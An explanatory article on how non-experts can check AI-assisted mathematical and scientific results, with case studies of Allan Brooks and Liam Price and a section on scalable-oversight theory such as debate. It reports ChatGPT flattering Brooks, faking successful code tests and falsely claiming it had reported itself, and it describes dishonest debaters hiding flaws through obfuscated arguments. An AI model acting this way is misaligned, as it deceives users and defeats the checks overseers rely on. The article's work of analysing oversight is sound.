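# How non-experts can check formal results produced with AI help

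## What has to be checked, and what a non-expert lacks

People now use AI models to derive theorems, build theories, write analysis code and run experiments in fields they have never studied. The output is often a *formal result*, a claim precise enough to prove, compute or test, such as a theorem, a model with equations, an algorithm or a statistical finding. Some of these results are correct, but many are errors that the model confirmed. A *non-expert* is a person who could not have produced the result alone and cannot reliably judge it by reading it, even if they are skilled in another field, like a surgeon with a new theory of gravity. AI safety researchers study a wider version of this problem under the name *scalable oversight*, meaning methods by which a weaker judge, human or machine, can reliably evaluate the work of a more capable AI system.

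### One formula, five questions

Suppose a user notices that n² + n + 41 gives 41, 43, 47 and 53 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3. All four are prime, meaning each is divisible only by 1 and itself. The user conjectures that the formula gives a prime for every whole number n and asks a chatbot to check. The chatbot tests n = 0 to 39, gets a prime every time and congratulates the user.

The claim fails at n = 40, where the value is 1681, or 41 × 41. Since n² + n equals n × (n + 1), the formula at n = 40 gives 40 × 41 + 41, which is forty-one 41s. So the answer to the first question, whether the statement is true, is no. The factorisation is a *certificate* for that answer, meaning extra information that comes with an answer and makes it quick to check. Anyone who can multiply can confirm it without a computer, and it doesn't matter who found it.

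Whether the argument proves the statement is a separate question. The weaker claim that n² + n + 41 is always odd is true and would pass the same 40 tests, but those tests don't settle n = 40 or n = 4,000,000. A proof covers every n. Either n or n + 1 is even, so their product, n² + n, is even, and adding 41 makes the result odd.

The user also has to check what the result means. The 40 tests do prove that the formula gives primes from n = 0 to n = 39, but a user who announces this as "a formula for the primes" has misdescribed a correct theorem. Professionals and their readers can make the same mistake. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the primes are spaced, was still open in August 2026. That month, Howlett explained in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Anthropic's model Claude had made progress on a related problem but had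 not proved the hypothesis. Sometimes the problem itself is vague. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of some of them (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

The formula is not new, since Leonhard Euler published it, shifted by one, in the eighteenth century. Number theorists have since shown that only six numbers, the largest of which is 41, give an unbroken run of this kind when used as the constant term.

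The last question is whether the test could have failed. The 40 successes would have occurred whether the formula always worked or first failed at n = 40, so they could not distinguish between the two. This is *false confirmation*, apparent support that would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. Testing the next ten values would have been more informative than testing the first 40, because four of them (n = 40, 41, 44 and 49) give numbers that are not prime.

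People disagree about how strictly to apply this last question outside mathematics. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a September 2025 post by the LessWrong user eggsyntax, tells would-be discoverers to state a quantitative hypothesis, register its predictions in advance and run an experiment that would expose the hypothesis if it were false. A commenter objected that plenty of real science has no hypothesis or no experiment, such as building an instrument or finding a simpler explanation for existing data. The reply was that people already fooled by a chatbot would seize on any exemption. Both points seem right. A result can be good science without such a test, but it then needs other support, which a non-expert rarely has.

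### Six ways to be wrong

AI-assisted results fail in a handful of recurring ways.

- An invalid step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open mathematical problems. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, a sign error has since led to the retraction of three of them.
- A trivial or vacuous statement. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, reprints a dialogue that Tim Gowers imagined in 2000. A mathematician asks whether every large enough set of a certain kind contains three evenly spaced numbers, and the computer answers yes: take a spacing of zero. A vacuous statement is true because it concerns nothing at all, like "every even prime above 2 is a perfect square".
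- A known result that someone presents as new. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia went through 700 of the Erdős problems listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 13 that it addressed, and eight of those already had solutions in the literature. The other five seemed new, though *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the number at four.
- Faulty code. A program can test whether a number is prime by trying every divisor up to its square root. If the code stops just below the square root, it tries the divisors of 1681 up to 40, finds none and reports a prime. It would still catch the next failure, 1763 = 41 × 43, so the bug hides exactly one counterexample, which happens to be the first.
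- A test that could not fail. A user who spots a pattern in ten numbers and then "tests" it on the same ten has learned nothing.
- An invented source. Asked who first proved the prime formula, a model may supply an author, a journal and a page number for a paper that nobody wrote.

The first kind of error can occur at many points in a long argument. Kontorovich calculates that if each step is right 99% of the time, and the steps succeed or fail independently, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. This is a poor forecast, since a system that rechecks and repairs its own steps can do far better. But it explains why a proof can look right on every page a reader samples and still be wrong.

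The square-root bug shows why it matters how someone repeats the work. Rerunning the same program is *reproduction*, which means repeating the same analysis on the same data to see whether it gives the reported numbers. The rerun will give the same numbers, with the same error. *Reanalysis* tests the same question on the same data with other defensible choices, such as a different rule for leaving out participants. Neither is automatically an *independent check*, which is one whose errors don't share a cause with the errors in the original work. Multiplying 41 by 41 on paper is independent of the program. A second chatbot is less independent, to the extent that it learned from the same text and makes the same mistakes.

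### What experts have

A number theorist would not have needed 40 tests, because experts know where a given type of claim tends to fail. For a formula ending in 41, the obvious case to check is n = 41, where 41 divides every term. Experts also have a sense of what is plausible. They would doubt this conjecture before computing any values, because they know the textbook result that no formula built from whole-number multiples of powers of n gives only primes, unless it gives the same prime every time. Kontorovich lists the signals mathematicians use to judge a stranger's paper: how good the exposition is, whether the author applies techniques in standard ways, how the proof handles edge cases and whether the claims fit what others have proved.

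Knowledge of earlier work is harder to acquire, even for specialists. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site went from "open" to "solved", and some of these solutions were years old, according to Quanta Magazine. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) concludes from the Aletheia study that some problems stayed open only because their solutions in the literature had been overlooked. If the curators of a list can miss a solution, a newcomer who finds nothing in an afternoon of searching has weak evidence that a result is new. A commenter on eggsyntax's post proposes the more realistic standard that people who claim an advance should know the state of the art, or be a few steps from learning the parts they don't know.

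Experts also have colleagues who question their results. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes such scrutiny of the first Erdős problem that the mathematical community accepted as solved by an AI system on its own. The problem's wording on the site was vague and Erdős's intention was unclear, so people first had to agree on what the question was. Some people believed the solution relied on a human observation until others, including Terence Tao, vouched that it did not. A contributor known as KoishiChan, who had a record of finding earlier solutions to problems that AI was said to have solved, looked for one and found none. These checks concerned meaning, credit and novelty rather than the proof's logic, and they required several people who knew the subject and had no stake in the answer.

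A non-expert working alone usually has the chatbot in place of those people, and two tendencies make it a poor substitute. Experimenters have measured the first, *sycophancy*, which is a model's tendency to agree with or praise what the user already believes. The second is the user's *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking and to discount evidence against it. They compound each other because the user tends to trust the model's agreement.

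### Why good prose no longer helps

Readers who could not follow a technical argument used to be able to judge it partly by its writing, because precise technical prose took years to learn and people who had learned it usually knew their subject. Language models now produce such prose easily, whether or not the claims are sound.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether complex writing still signals quality when a model has helped to write a paper. They used word patterns in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, posted between January 2018 and June 2024, to estimate which ones had been written with a model's help. They scored the complexity of the writing from sentence length and syllables per word. They measured quality indirectly, by whether preprints posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference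 by June 2024. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a model, but with a lower chance among model-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their detection is imperfect and that the study cannot show that the models caused the reversal, since researchers who rely on them may differ in other ways. The data also stop in mid-2024, before the stronger reasoning models arrived. Still, it is hard to see why models that write better prose would restore the old signal. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to fall back on an author's reputation and institution instead, which would disadvantage an outsider whose result is right.

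Formal proof is one attempt to do without such signals. A *proof assistant* is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean, the proof assistant mathematicians use most, is also a programming language. It accepts a proof only if each step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from axioms or from results it has already checked. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems. People still have to check the *statement match*, that is, whether the statement the software checked means the same as the claim in ordinary language.

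### Base rates, and results that hold

A checker can accept an invalid result, which is a *false pass*, or reject a valid one, which is a *false rejection*. How likely a passed result is to be valid depends on how often each error occurs and on the *base rate*, the share of all claims of the same kind that are valid.

If 10 of 1,000 claims are valid, and a checker passes 90% of the valid claims and 10% of the invalid ones, it passes 9 valid claims and 99 invalid ones. Only about 8% of the claims that pass are valid, even though the checker judges 90% of all the claims correctly. The share of passing claims that are valid rises to 90% if 500 of the 1,000 claims are valid, because the same checker then passes 450 valid claims and 50 invalid ones. It also rises to about 90% if only 10 claims are valid but the checker passes one in 1,000 invalid claims, because it then passes 9 valid claims and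 about 1 invalid one.

The 1% is an invented figure. Eggsyntax writes that many more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs, but gives no count. The base rate also depends heavily on which claims count as "the same kind". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and released results on 372, roughly 9%. That is a success rate on problems, which differs from the base rate of correct results among the released claims. Within days of the release there had been three withdrawals and 14 repairs, which suggests that most of the released claims were sound. A stranger's theory of everything, worked out over weeks of friendly conversation with a chatbot, belongs to a group with a much lower base rate, even if the underlying model is just as good.

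Results need checking even when most of them are correct. Kontorovich imagines a system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct, and would not rely on it, because a mathematician who builds on the incorrect paper loses all the work that depends on it. He concedes that the published literature may be no more than 99% correct. That rate is high enough for someone who only wants a plausible idea to explore.

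Still, AI involvement doesn't show that a proof is wrong. AI systems proved major open results in 2026, and *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) refers to dozens of open problems solved within a few months by AI or by people with heavy AI help. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis. Claimed proofs of it appear every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic who had worked with Claude, released a proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several separately written programs had checked it. A check that is so unlikely to pass a false proof can overcome a very low base rate. Alpöge was an expert,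 but the certification did not rely on his reputation. A 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human, appeared online the day he released his, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

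## Case reports: claims that failed and claims that held

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto, believed that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old in south-west England, gave ChatGPT an open problem and got back what looked like a proof. Neither man could judge the output by reading it. Brooks's theory had no mathematical substance, while Price's proof led to a theorem that specialists and software have since confirmed.

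### Allan Brooks

Brooks gave reporters his entire chat history, so the record of his case is unusually full. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, 2025), a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next, analysed a transcript of more than 3,000 pages. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), in the magazine Toronto Life, adds dates and Brooks's own recollections. Brooks and the New York Times have both sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but the main facts come from the transcript.

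The conversation began on 6 May with a question about pi. Brooks, who had not finished high school, remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT praised the insight. Within days the conversation had produced "chronoarithmics", a framework in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT called one of his ideas revolutionary and told him that the framework was worth patenting and could break the encryption that protects banks. Later it added claims about a levitation machine and a decoded radio signal from space.

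Hill and Freedman report that Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. When he pointed out his lack of schooling, it listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran OpenAI's safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. By Milton's account, ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of the exchanges and flattered him as unique in 91%. When a source agrees this often, its agreement is almost no evidence that a claim is correct, even though repeated agreement feels like mounting evidence.

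Brooks also asked for proof, and ChatGPT supplied tests. The first was the knapsack problem, which asks how to choose items of known weight and value so that a bag with a weight limit holds as much value as possible. ChatGPT guided him through running code he didn't understand, which took hours on his old laptop. The next test was in cryptography. According to Hill and Freedman, ChatGPT began by writing real programs, made little progress and then falsely reported success. They consulted the mathematician Terence Tao, who was not persuaded by the formulas or the programs. He told them that a language model asked for code to verify something will often take the easiest path and cheat. Some of the computing ran on Brooks's laptop, but ChatGPT had made the claim, designed the tests and interpreted the output.

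A stranger can easily test a code-breaking claim by encrypting a short message and waiting for the plain text. Brooks had a chance to take roughly this kind of test. At ChatGPT's urging, he had written to security agencies and cryptographers. The only reply came from someone Hill and Freedman describe as a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof and, by Milton's account, sent puzzles to solve with the theory. Neither article reports a solution, and the correspondence stopped. ChatGPT attributed everyone else's silence to the seriousness of the findings and told Brooks that a security agency was probably watching him. Brooks accepted that explanation and so took the silence as further confirmation.

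Four of Brooks's friends saw screenshots and were enthusiastic, but they had only the chatbot's account to go on. His older brother told him to snap out of it. Brooks took that objection to ChatGPT, which replied at length about why he was not delusional.

Brooks stopped believing his theory after checking it a second time with another chatbot, Google's Gemini. The first time, Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, he would be a genius on an almost unprecedented level. He then wrote to dozens of researchers about the supposed signal from space. Even the junior ones ignored him, which he found hard to explain away. On 24 May he opened a new Gemini chat. He had realised that his earlier questions were leading, so he presented the claim as a neutral hypothetical and asked for the odds that it was wrong. Gemini put the chance of a real discovery at "approaching 0%". Brooks then spent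 half an hour passing replies between Gemini and ChatGPT until ChatGPT said that the whole thing was fake.

Hill and Freedman credit the fresh start for Gemini's final answer. They gave excerpts of the ChatGPT conversation, each under 20 messages long, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both models kept confirming the breakthrough wherever in the conversation they started. But Gemini had apparently also been new to the theory the first time, when it flattered Brooks, so the neutral wording probably mattered too. The final answer was also a weaker check than it seemed, because Gemini judged a description of the theory and verified no formula. The answer was close to the base rate, which is that people who report such things are nearly always wrong. That was right for Brooks, but a model that had seen only a one-sentence description of Price's claim might have given the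 same answer and been wrong.

ChatGPT's confession was no more reliable than its praise. In the same exchange, it wrote that it had reported itself to OpenAI staff. Adler knew ChatGPT had no such function, and OpenAI confirmed this.

Two other people gave up their beliefs after different checks, neither of which required anyone to understand a theory. Milton describes Joe Alary, whose chatbot had convinced him that he was close to a grand unified theory of physics. After months of work and more than $25,000 spent on computing equipment, he sent his files to programmers he had hired, who found blocks of meaningless pseudo-code, each saved over the last. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man named James, who was convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot until he recognised his own story a few paragraphs into the Times report on Brooks.

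### Liam Price and Erdős problem 1196

Price also had an early failure, with a result that turned out not to be new. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how he and Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, began giving batches of Erdős problems to ChatGPT in December 2025. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a solution to problem 333 on Thomas Bloom's website and announced it as the first that a model had found entirely on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that he had now made this mistake twice and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

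Problem 1196 concerns *primitive sets*, sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Each member a adds 1/(a log a) to the set's score, where log is the natural logarithm. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in 1966 that if every member is at least x, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had settled a related conjecture in his doctoral thesis, had proved the best known limit, about 1.399. As with the formula for primes, no number of computed examples could have confirmed the conjecture.

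On 13 April 2026, Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. The model took about 80 minutes to find a solution and another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Price knew nothing of the problem's history. He told Scientific American that the model had produced "what looked like a right solution" (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*).

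He could see that Bloom's site listed the problem as open and that the output claimed to answer it, but he says he lacks the mathematics to verify such proofs. According to Quanta Magazine, he usually gives a solution to a fresh instance of the chatbot, asks it to check the work, and repeats this until he has something that looks workable. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that he and Barreto have ChatGPT find its own errors and try again until it approves the proof.

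A loop that stops at the first approval is a weak test, because with enough rounds a bad proof is likely to get through. Suppose a fresh chatbot wrongly passes a bad proof one time in ten, and its errors are independent from round to round. The chance that it approves at least one of ten bad proofs is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and only experiments can show how well a second model finds errors. Still, a loop like this can help decide what is worth showing to a mathematician.

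Barreto realised that the proof was special and alerted experts. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "quite poor" and that it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened the proof. Tao said that the model had not started with the standard moves that everyone else who had worked on the problem had used.

The central idea is to take a number and keep dividing it by randomly chosen factors, so that each number in the resulting chain divides the one before it. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain, so the probabilities that the chain passes through each member of the set add up to at most 1. If the chain passes through each member a with probability close to 1/(a log a), then the set's score is also at most about 1.

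The remaining step is to find a random rule that gives those probabilities. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that divides n by a factor q with probability Λ(q)/log n. The von Mangoldt function Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. From 12, the chain divides by 3 with probability log 3/log 12, about 44%, and by 2 or by 4 with probability log 2/log 12, about 28% each. These add up to 100% because 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, so the logarithms add up to log 12. One version of the proof reverses this rule and builds chains upwards from 1, which makes the probability of passing through a large number n very close to 1/(n log n). A non-expert can follow this much and still be unable to tell whether "very close" is close enough, and a wrong proof could easily fail at that step.

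Lean provided a check that did not depend on anyone's reading of the argument. Castelvecchi reports that Barreto used software from the start-up Math Inc. to formalise and certify the solution. Alexeev and colleagues call the software Gauss and describe the Lean proof as a version of their own. The Lean check therefore applies to the theorem, whatever flaws the model's first draft had. Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196* now lists the problem as proved, with a proof verified in Lean. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1196*, an entry in a public collection of formally stated conjectures, states the question in Lean, so readers can compare that statement with the one Math Inc. proved.

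The paper appeared in early May with eight authors, among them Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao. The human authors reviewed the final proofs. The same method settled three more open conjectures and gave shorter proofs of two known theorems. The shorter proofs are reassuring because a method with a hidden flaw might well have contradicted a known result. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Tao (2026) wrote that AI tools had made finding and verifying the proof very fast, but that turning it into something people could understand still took slow expert work. At that point, only two of the paper's six main theorems had Lean proofs.

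Tao also worried about survivor bias. In the discussion on Bloom's page, he noted that people were running thousands of instances of these models on Erdős problems and reporting almost only the successes. He suggested announcing repeat runs on problem 1196 in advance and committing to publish the results either way. The consultancy Arb Research sent him ten runs of GPT-5.4 Pro, in which the model had been told not to search the internet. On a quick reading, Tao found that eight runs ended with a claimed proof and two with only a rating of the conjecture as plausible. Several reached a sharper form of the result, and none highlighted the von Mangoldt rule used in the original proof. These runs suggest that Price's result was not just luck, though claimed successes from a single model are weaker evidence than checked proofs would be.

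Luck may have played a larger part in getting experts to read it. Brooks wrote to dozens of strangers and got one reply. Price's output answered a precise question that others had posed 60 years earlier, on a site that specialists already followed. He also had a friend who could recognise its value, and the proof was less than a page long, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Few outsiders have all these advantages. Bloom complained to Quanta Magazine about 100-to-200-page papers that a model has written and checked and that no human has read or will read.

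### Eggsyntax's procedure

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, the September 2025 post by eggsyntax, is for people who have no Barreto to ask. It sets out three steps:

1. Ask a leading model that has never seen the idea, ideally from a new account and in any case with memory and personalisation switched off. Decide how much weight its answer will carry before reading it.
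2. Preregister a quantitative prediction and the planned analysis, then run the experiment.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the model's evaluation and the test data, and politely ask people for feedback.

The post supplies a prompt for the first step. In it, the user asks the model to assess whether "the attached project" is valid and novel, look for mathematical errors, and assign probabilities to competing hypotheses. The user's last request is for an email to the author, so that the user does not appear to be the author. Eggsyntax includes this because models often validate work that users present as their own.

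Brooks's two Gemini chats fit this advice fairly well. Leading questions brought flattery, and neutral ones brought a rejection. He had not decided beforehand how much weight to give either answer, so he was free to take comfort in the flattering one. He also showed Gemini's criticism to ChatGPT, which had produced the idea. The post warns against this because the original chatbot may talk the user out of the criticism. In his case the exchange helped, because Gemini kept rejecting ChatGPT's rebuttals. Someone whose second model accepted the rebuttals could easily have ended up reassured.

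The post recommends GPT-5-Thinking or Claude Opus 4.1 "as of 09/2025", months before Price used GPT-5.4 Pro, so its choice of models is out of date. Its advice to use a model with no history of the conversation doesn't depend on the model version.

The second step has a bigger gap. Eggsyntax concedes in a footnote that the step "doesn't quite apply" to pure mathematics. Eggsyntax says that people working in that field probably need feedback from a different source, but doesn't suggest one, citing a lack of qualifications. Price's problem falls into this gap because no experiment could have confirmed his theorem. Specialists and Lean checked it instead.

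Charlie Steiner, the commenter who objected to the second step, thought it was wrong even for empirical science. He saw science as a cultural process of finding things out together, with no fixed set of requirements. One person may design an experiment and leave others to run it. Steiner also worried that would-be discoverers would think the standards were meant to exclude them. But he thought the steps were useful because they let an unknown person convince scientists without requiring much work from them. He preferred to judge whether the person had done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists.

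Eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the step without exemptions, because the post had to be short enough that the people who needed it would read it, and because many of the claims eggsyntax had seen were too vague to yield any advance prediction. The strict version seems better for someone in Brooks's position. Chronoarithmics had an impressive name and a list of applications, but asking for one number that it predicted and ordinary mathematics did not might have exposed it in the first week.

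Another commenter doubted that a model could help anyone produce meaningful new research beyond their own ability. The commenter thought models were useful only when the task was very easy, when precision didn't matter, or when the user could have done the work anyway. Eggsyntax called that too strong, and seven months later Price's proof was a clear counterexample.

### Claims that nobody reports

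Nobody knows how many people believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot, or how many of them are right. Journalists cover amateurs who solve famous problems and people who are seriously harmed. Someone who drops an idea after a discouraging answer from a second model goes unrecorded, as does someone who proves a minor lemma. The support group that Brooks helps to run had more than 200 members by January 2026, according to Milton, but they joined because of harm, some are relatives of the person affected, and not all the delusions concerned science. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when Hill and Freedman published their report, so even a very rare outcome would produce many cases.

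The two main cases can't show which check made the difference, either, because Brooks used GPT-4o on a vague idea of his own, while Price used a much stronger model on a question that mathematicians had already made precise. To estimate how often such claims hold up, someone would have to record every attempt, including the failures. Google DeepMind came closer to this in May 2026, when it announced that an agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine. That is about 2.5%, for one agent on problems that people had already written in formal logic. No comparable count exists for theories like Brooks's.

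## Theory: when checking is easier than finding

In 1876 Édouard Lucas proved that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a 21-digit number, is not prime, but his method revealed no factors. Frank Nelson Cole presented two in 1903: 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Readers need some number theory to follow Lucas's proof, but they can check Cole's factors with one long multiplication. That check would be just as conclusive if the factors had come from a chatbot.

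Cole's factors are a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in *polynomial time*, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether a number has a factor other than 1 and itself. The kind of certificate that proves a "yes" may not help prove a "no". For example, failing to find factors of a large number does little to show that it has none.

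### Freivalds' test

Random questions can sometimes replace a certificate. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test for the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row. Each entry of the product combines a row of A with a column of B, so the top-left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The full product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose a chatbot gives C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], where the last entry is wrong.

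The user could redo the multiplication, but that is slow for large matrices. Freivalds' test picks a random list of 0s and 1s, called a vector and written r, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is correct, the two always agree. For this C, there are four possible vectors:

| r | B × r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
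| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because its 0 cancels the column containing the error. Two of the four vectors reveal the error, so a random one has a 1/2 probability of revealing it.

The test detects a wrong product of any size with probability at least 1/2. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if every row of D × r is zero, including row i. If the other entries of r stay fixed, switching the j-th from 0 to 1 changes row i of D × r by that non-zero entry, so at least one of the two values exposes the error. Twenty tests with independent vectors all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

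Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of single numbers. Each round of the test takes at most three million, so 20 rounds take at most 60 million.

Twenty successful tests are nearly conclusive here because a theorem limits how often a wrong product can pass. No such limit applied to the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, which passed 40 tests but is false. The limit holds whatever caused the error, and with exact arithmetic a correct product always passes. Even if only one product in 100 were correct, almost every product that passed all 20 tests would be correct.

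The vectors must be random and must not be available to the chatbot before it answers. If the user always tried (1, 0), a product wrong only in its second column would always pass. Allan Brooks's tests were weak for a similar reason, because ChatGPT both made the claims and designed the tests.

A similar method works for algebra. Suppose a chatbot claims that two long formulas, built from powers of x up to x¹⁰, are always equal. The user can substitute a random whole number between 1 and a million for x in both formulas and compare the results. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most ten values of x, so a false claim has at most a one in 100,000 chance of passing.

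### Questioning a prover nobody trusts

In an *interactive proof*, a weak checker puts random questions to a *prover* that it does not trust and that may be far more powerful. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look the same to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who sees two colours will always know, but one who is bluffing has to guess. After 20 right answers in a row, the man can be almost certain that the colours differ, because a bluffing friend would do that well less than once in a million attempts.

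*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) summarises how far such methods reach. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time checker can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a prover. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially long. The PCP theorem shows that an author can encode a written solution so that a reader who looks at only three random bits has a fixed chance of noticing if it is wrong.

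These methods need a task with a mathematically precise definition. The theorems can fail when a computation relies on human judgement, such as whether a contract is fair or a study has a serious flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid this problem by making two provers compete.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the competitive version as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

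One example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge asks her to split the total, and she gives 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob disputes the second figure, so Alice splits that range, and Bob again picks the half he disputes. After six splits they are arguing about one number, 91, which Alice counted as prime. Bob points out that it equals 7 × 13, and Alice loses. The judge has done a few additions and one multiplication. Doubling the range adds one more split, so about 100 splits would be enough for all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰.

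Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that the debate gives the right answer if both sides play optimally. The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes down every step of a computation and Bob points to one that doesn't follow. For a computation of a million simple logical operations, the judge reads about 20 bits to find the step and three more to check it.

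Optimal play is a demanding assumption. In the prime example, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error, and in the theorem both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system can play optimally, but they hope that debaters who come close will still be honest. Their proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They note that the debaters must be about equally strong, because Bob might be unable to refute the lies of a much stronger Alice. Two copies of one model are equally strong, but they may share blind spots.

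Debate also depends on the judge's abilities. Irving and colleagues imagine a layperson judging a proof thousands of pages long. The debaters narrow their dispute to one inference about "left adjoints", a term the judge doesn't know. If both agree that an object is a left adjoint and that left adjoints are unique, the judge can see that the object is unique without knowing what it is. But Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. A judge may also cling to a false belief, or be unable to weigh many pieces of weak evidence when a debate follows only one line of argument. Only experiments can show how well people judge debates.

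The facts that debaters reveal must also be real. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of digits. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The judge's task was easier in these debates because it had only two labels to choose between. The liar also could not fake a pixel, whereas a chatbot can make up a citation or a test result, and a person may not notice without checking the original.

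### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on debates between people, describes how a dishonest debater can win even when the opponent knows that the conclusion is false. The dishonest debater splits a flawed argument into many plausible steps so that neither side can tell which one is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

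Their simplest example again uses factoring. A person can show that a number has factors without finding them, as Lucas did. If 221 were prime, dividing 24²²⁰ by 221 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 81. The factors of 221, 13 and 17, are easy to find, but for a number with hundreds of digits the remainder may be quick to compute even when the factors are too hard to find. A dishonest debater can then claim that such a number is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but reliably saying which is in effect as hard as factoring the number.

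Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge for long, because the judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They worried more about their debates on physics problems, where they could build arguments of this kind for every question they studied. To build one, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending a true claim or has collected enough false ones to support almost anything.

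A sound argument and an obfuscated one look nearly the same to a judge. An error in ordinary prose stays in one place, so if one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 random steps has a 2% chance of finding it. Freivalds' test and the PCP encoding both make an error detectable in many places. In Freivalds' test, a single wrong entry in a matrix product causes at least half of all possible checks to fail.

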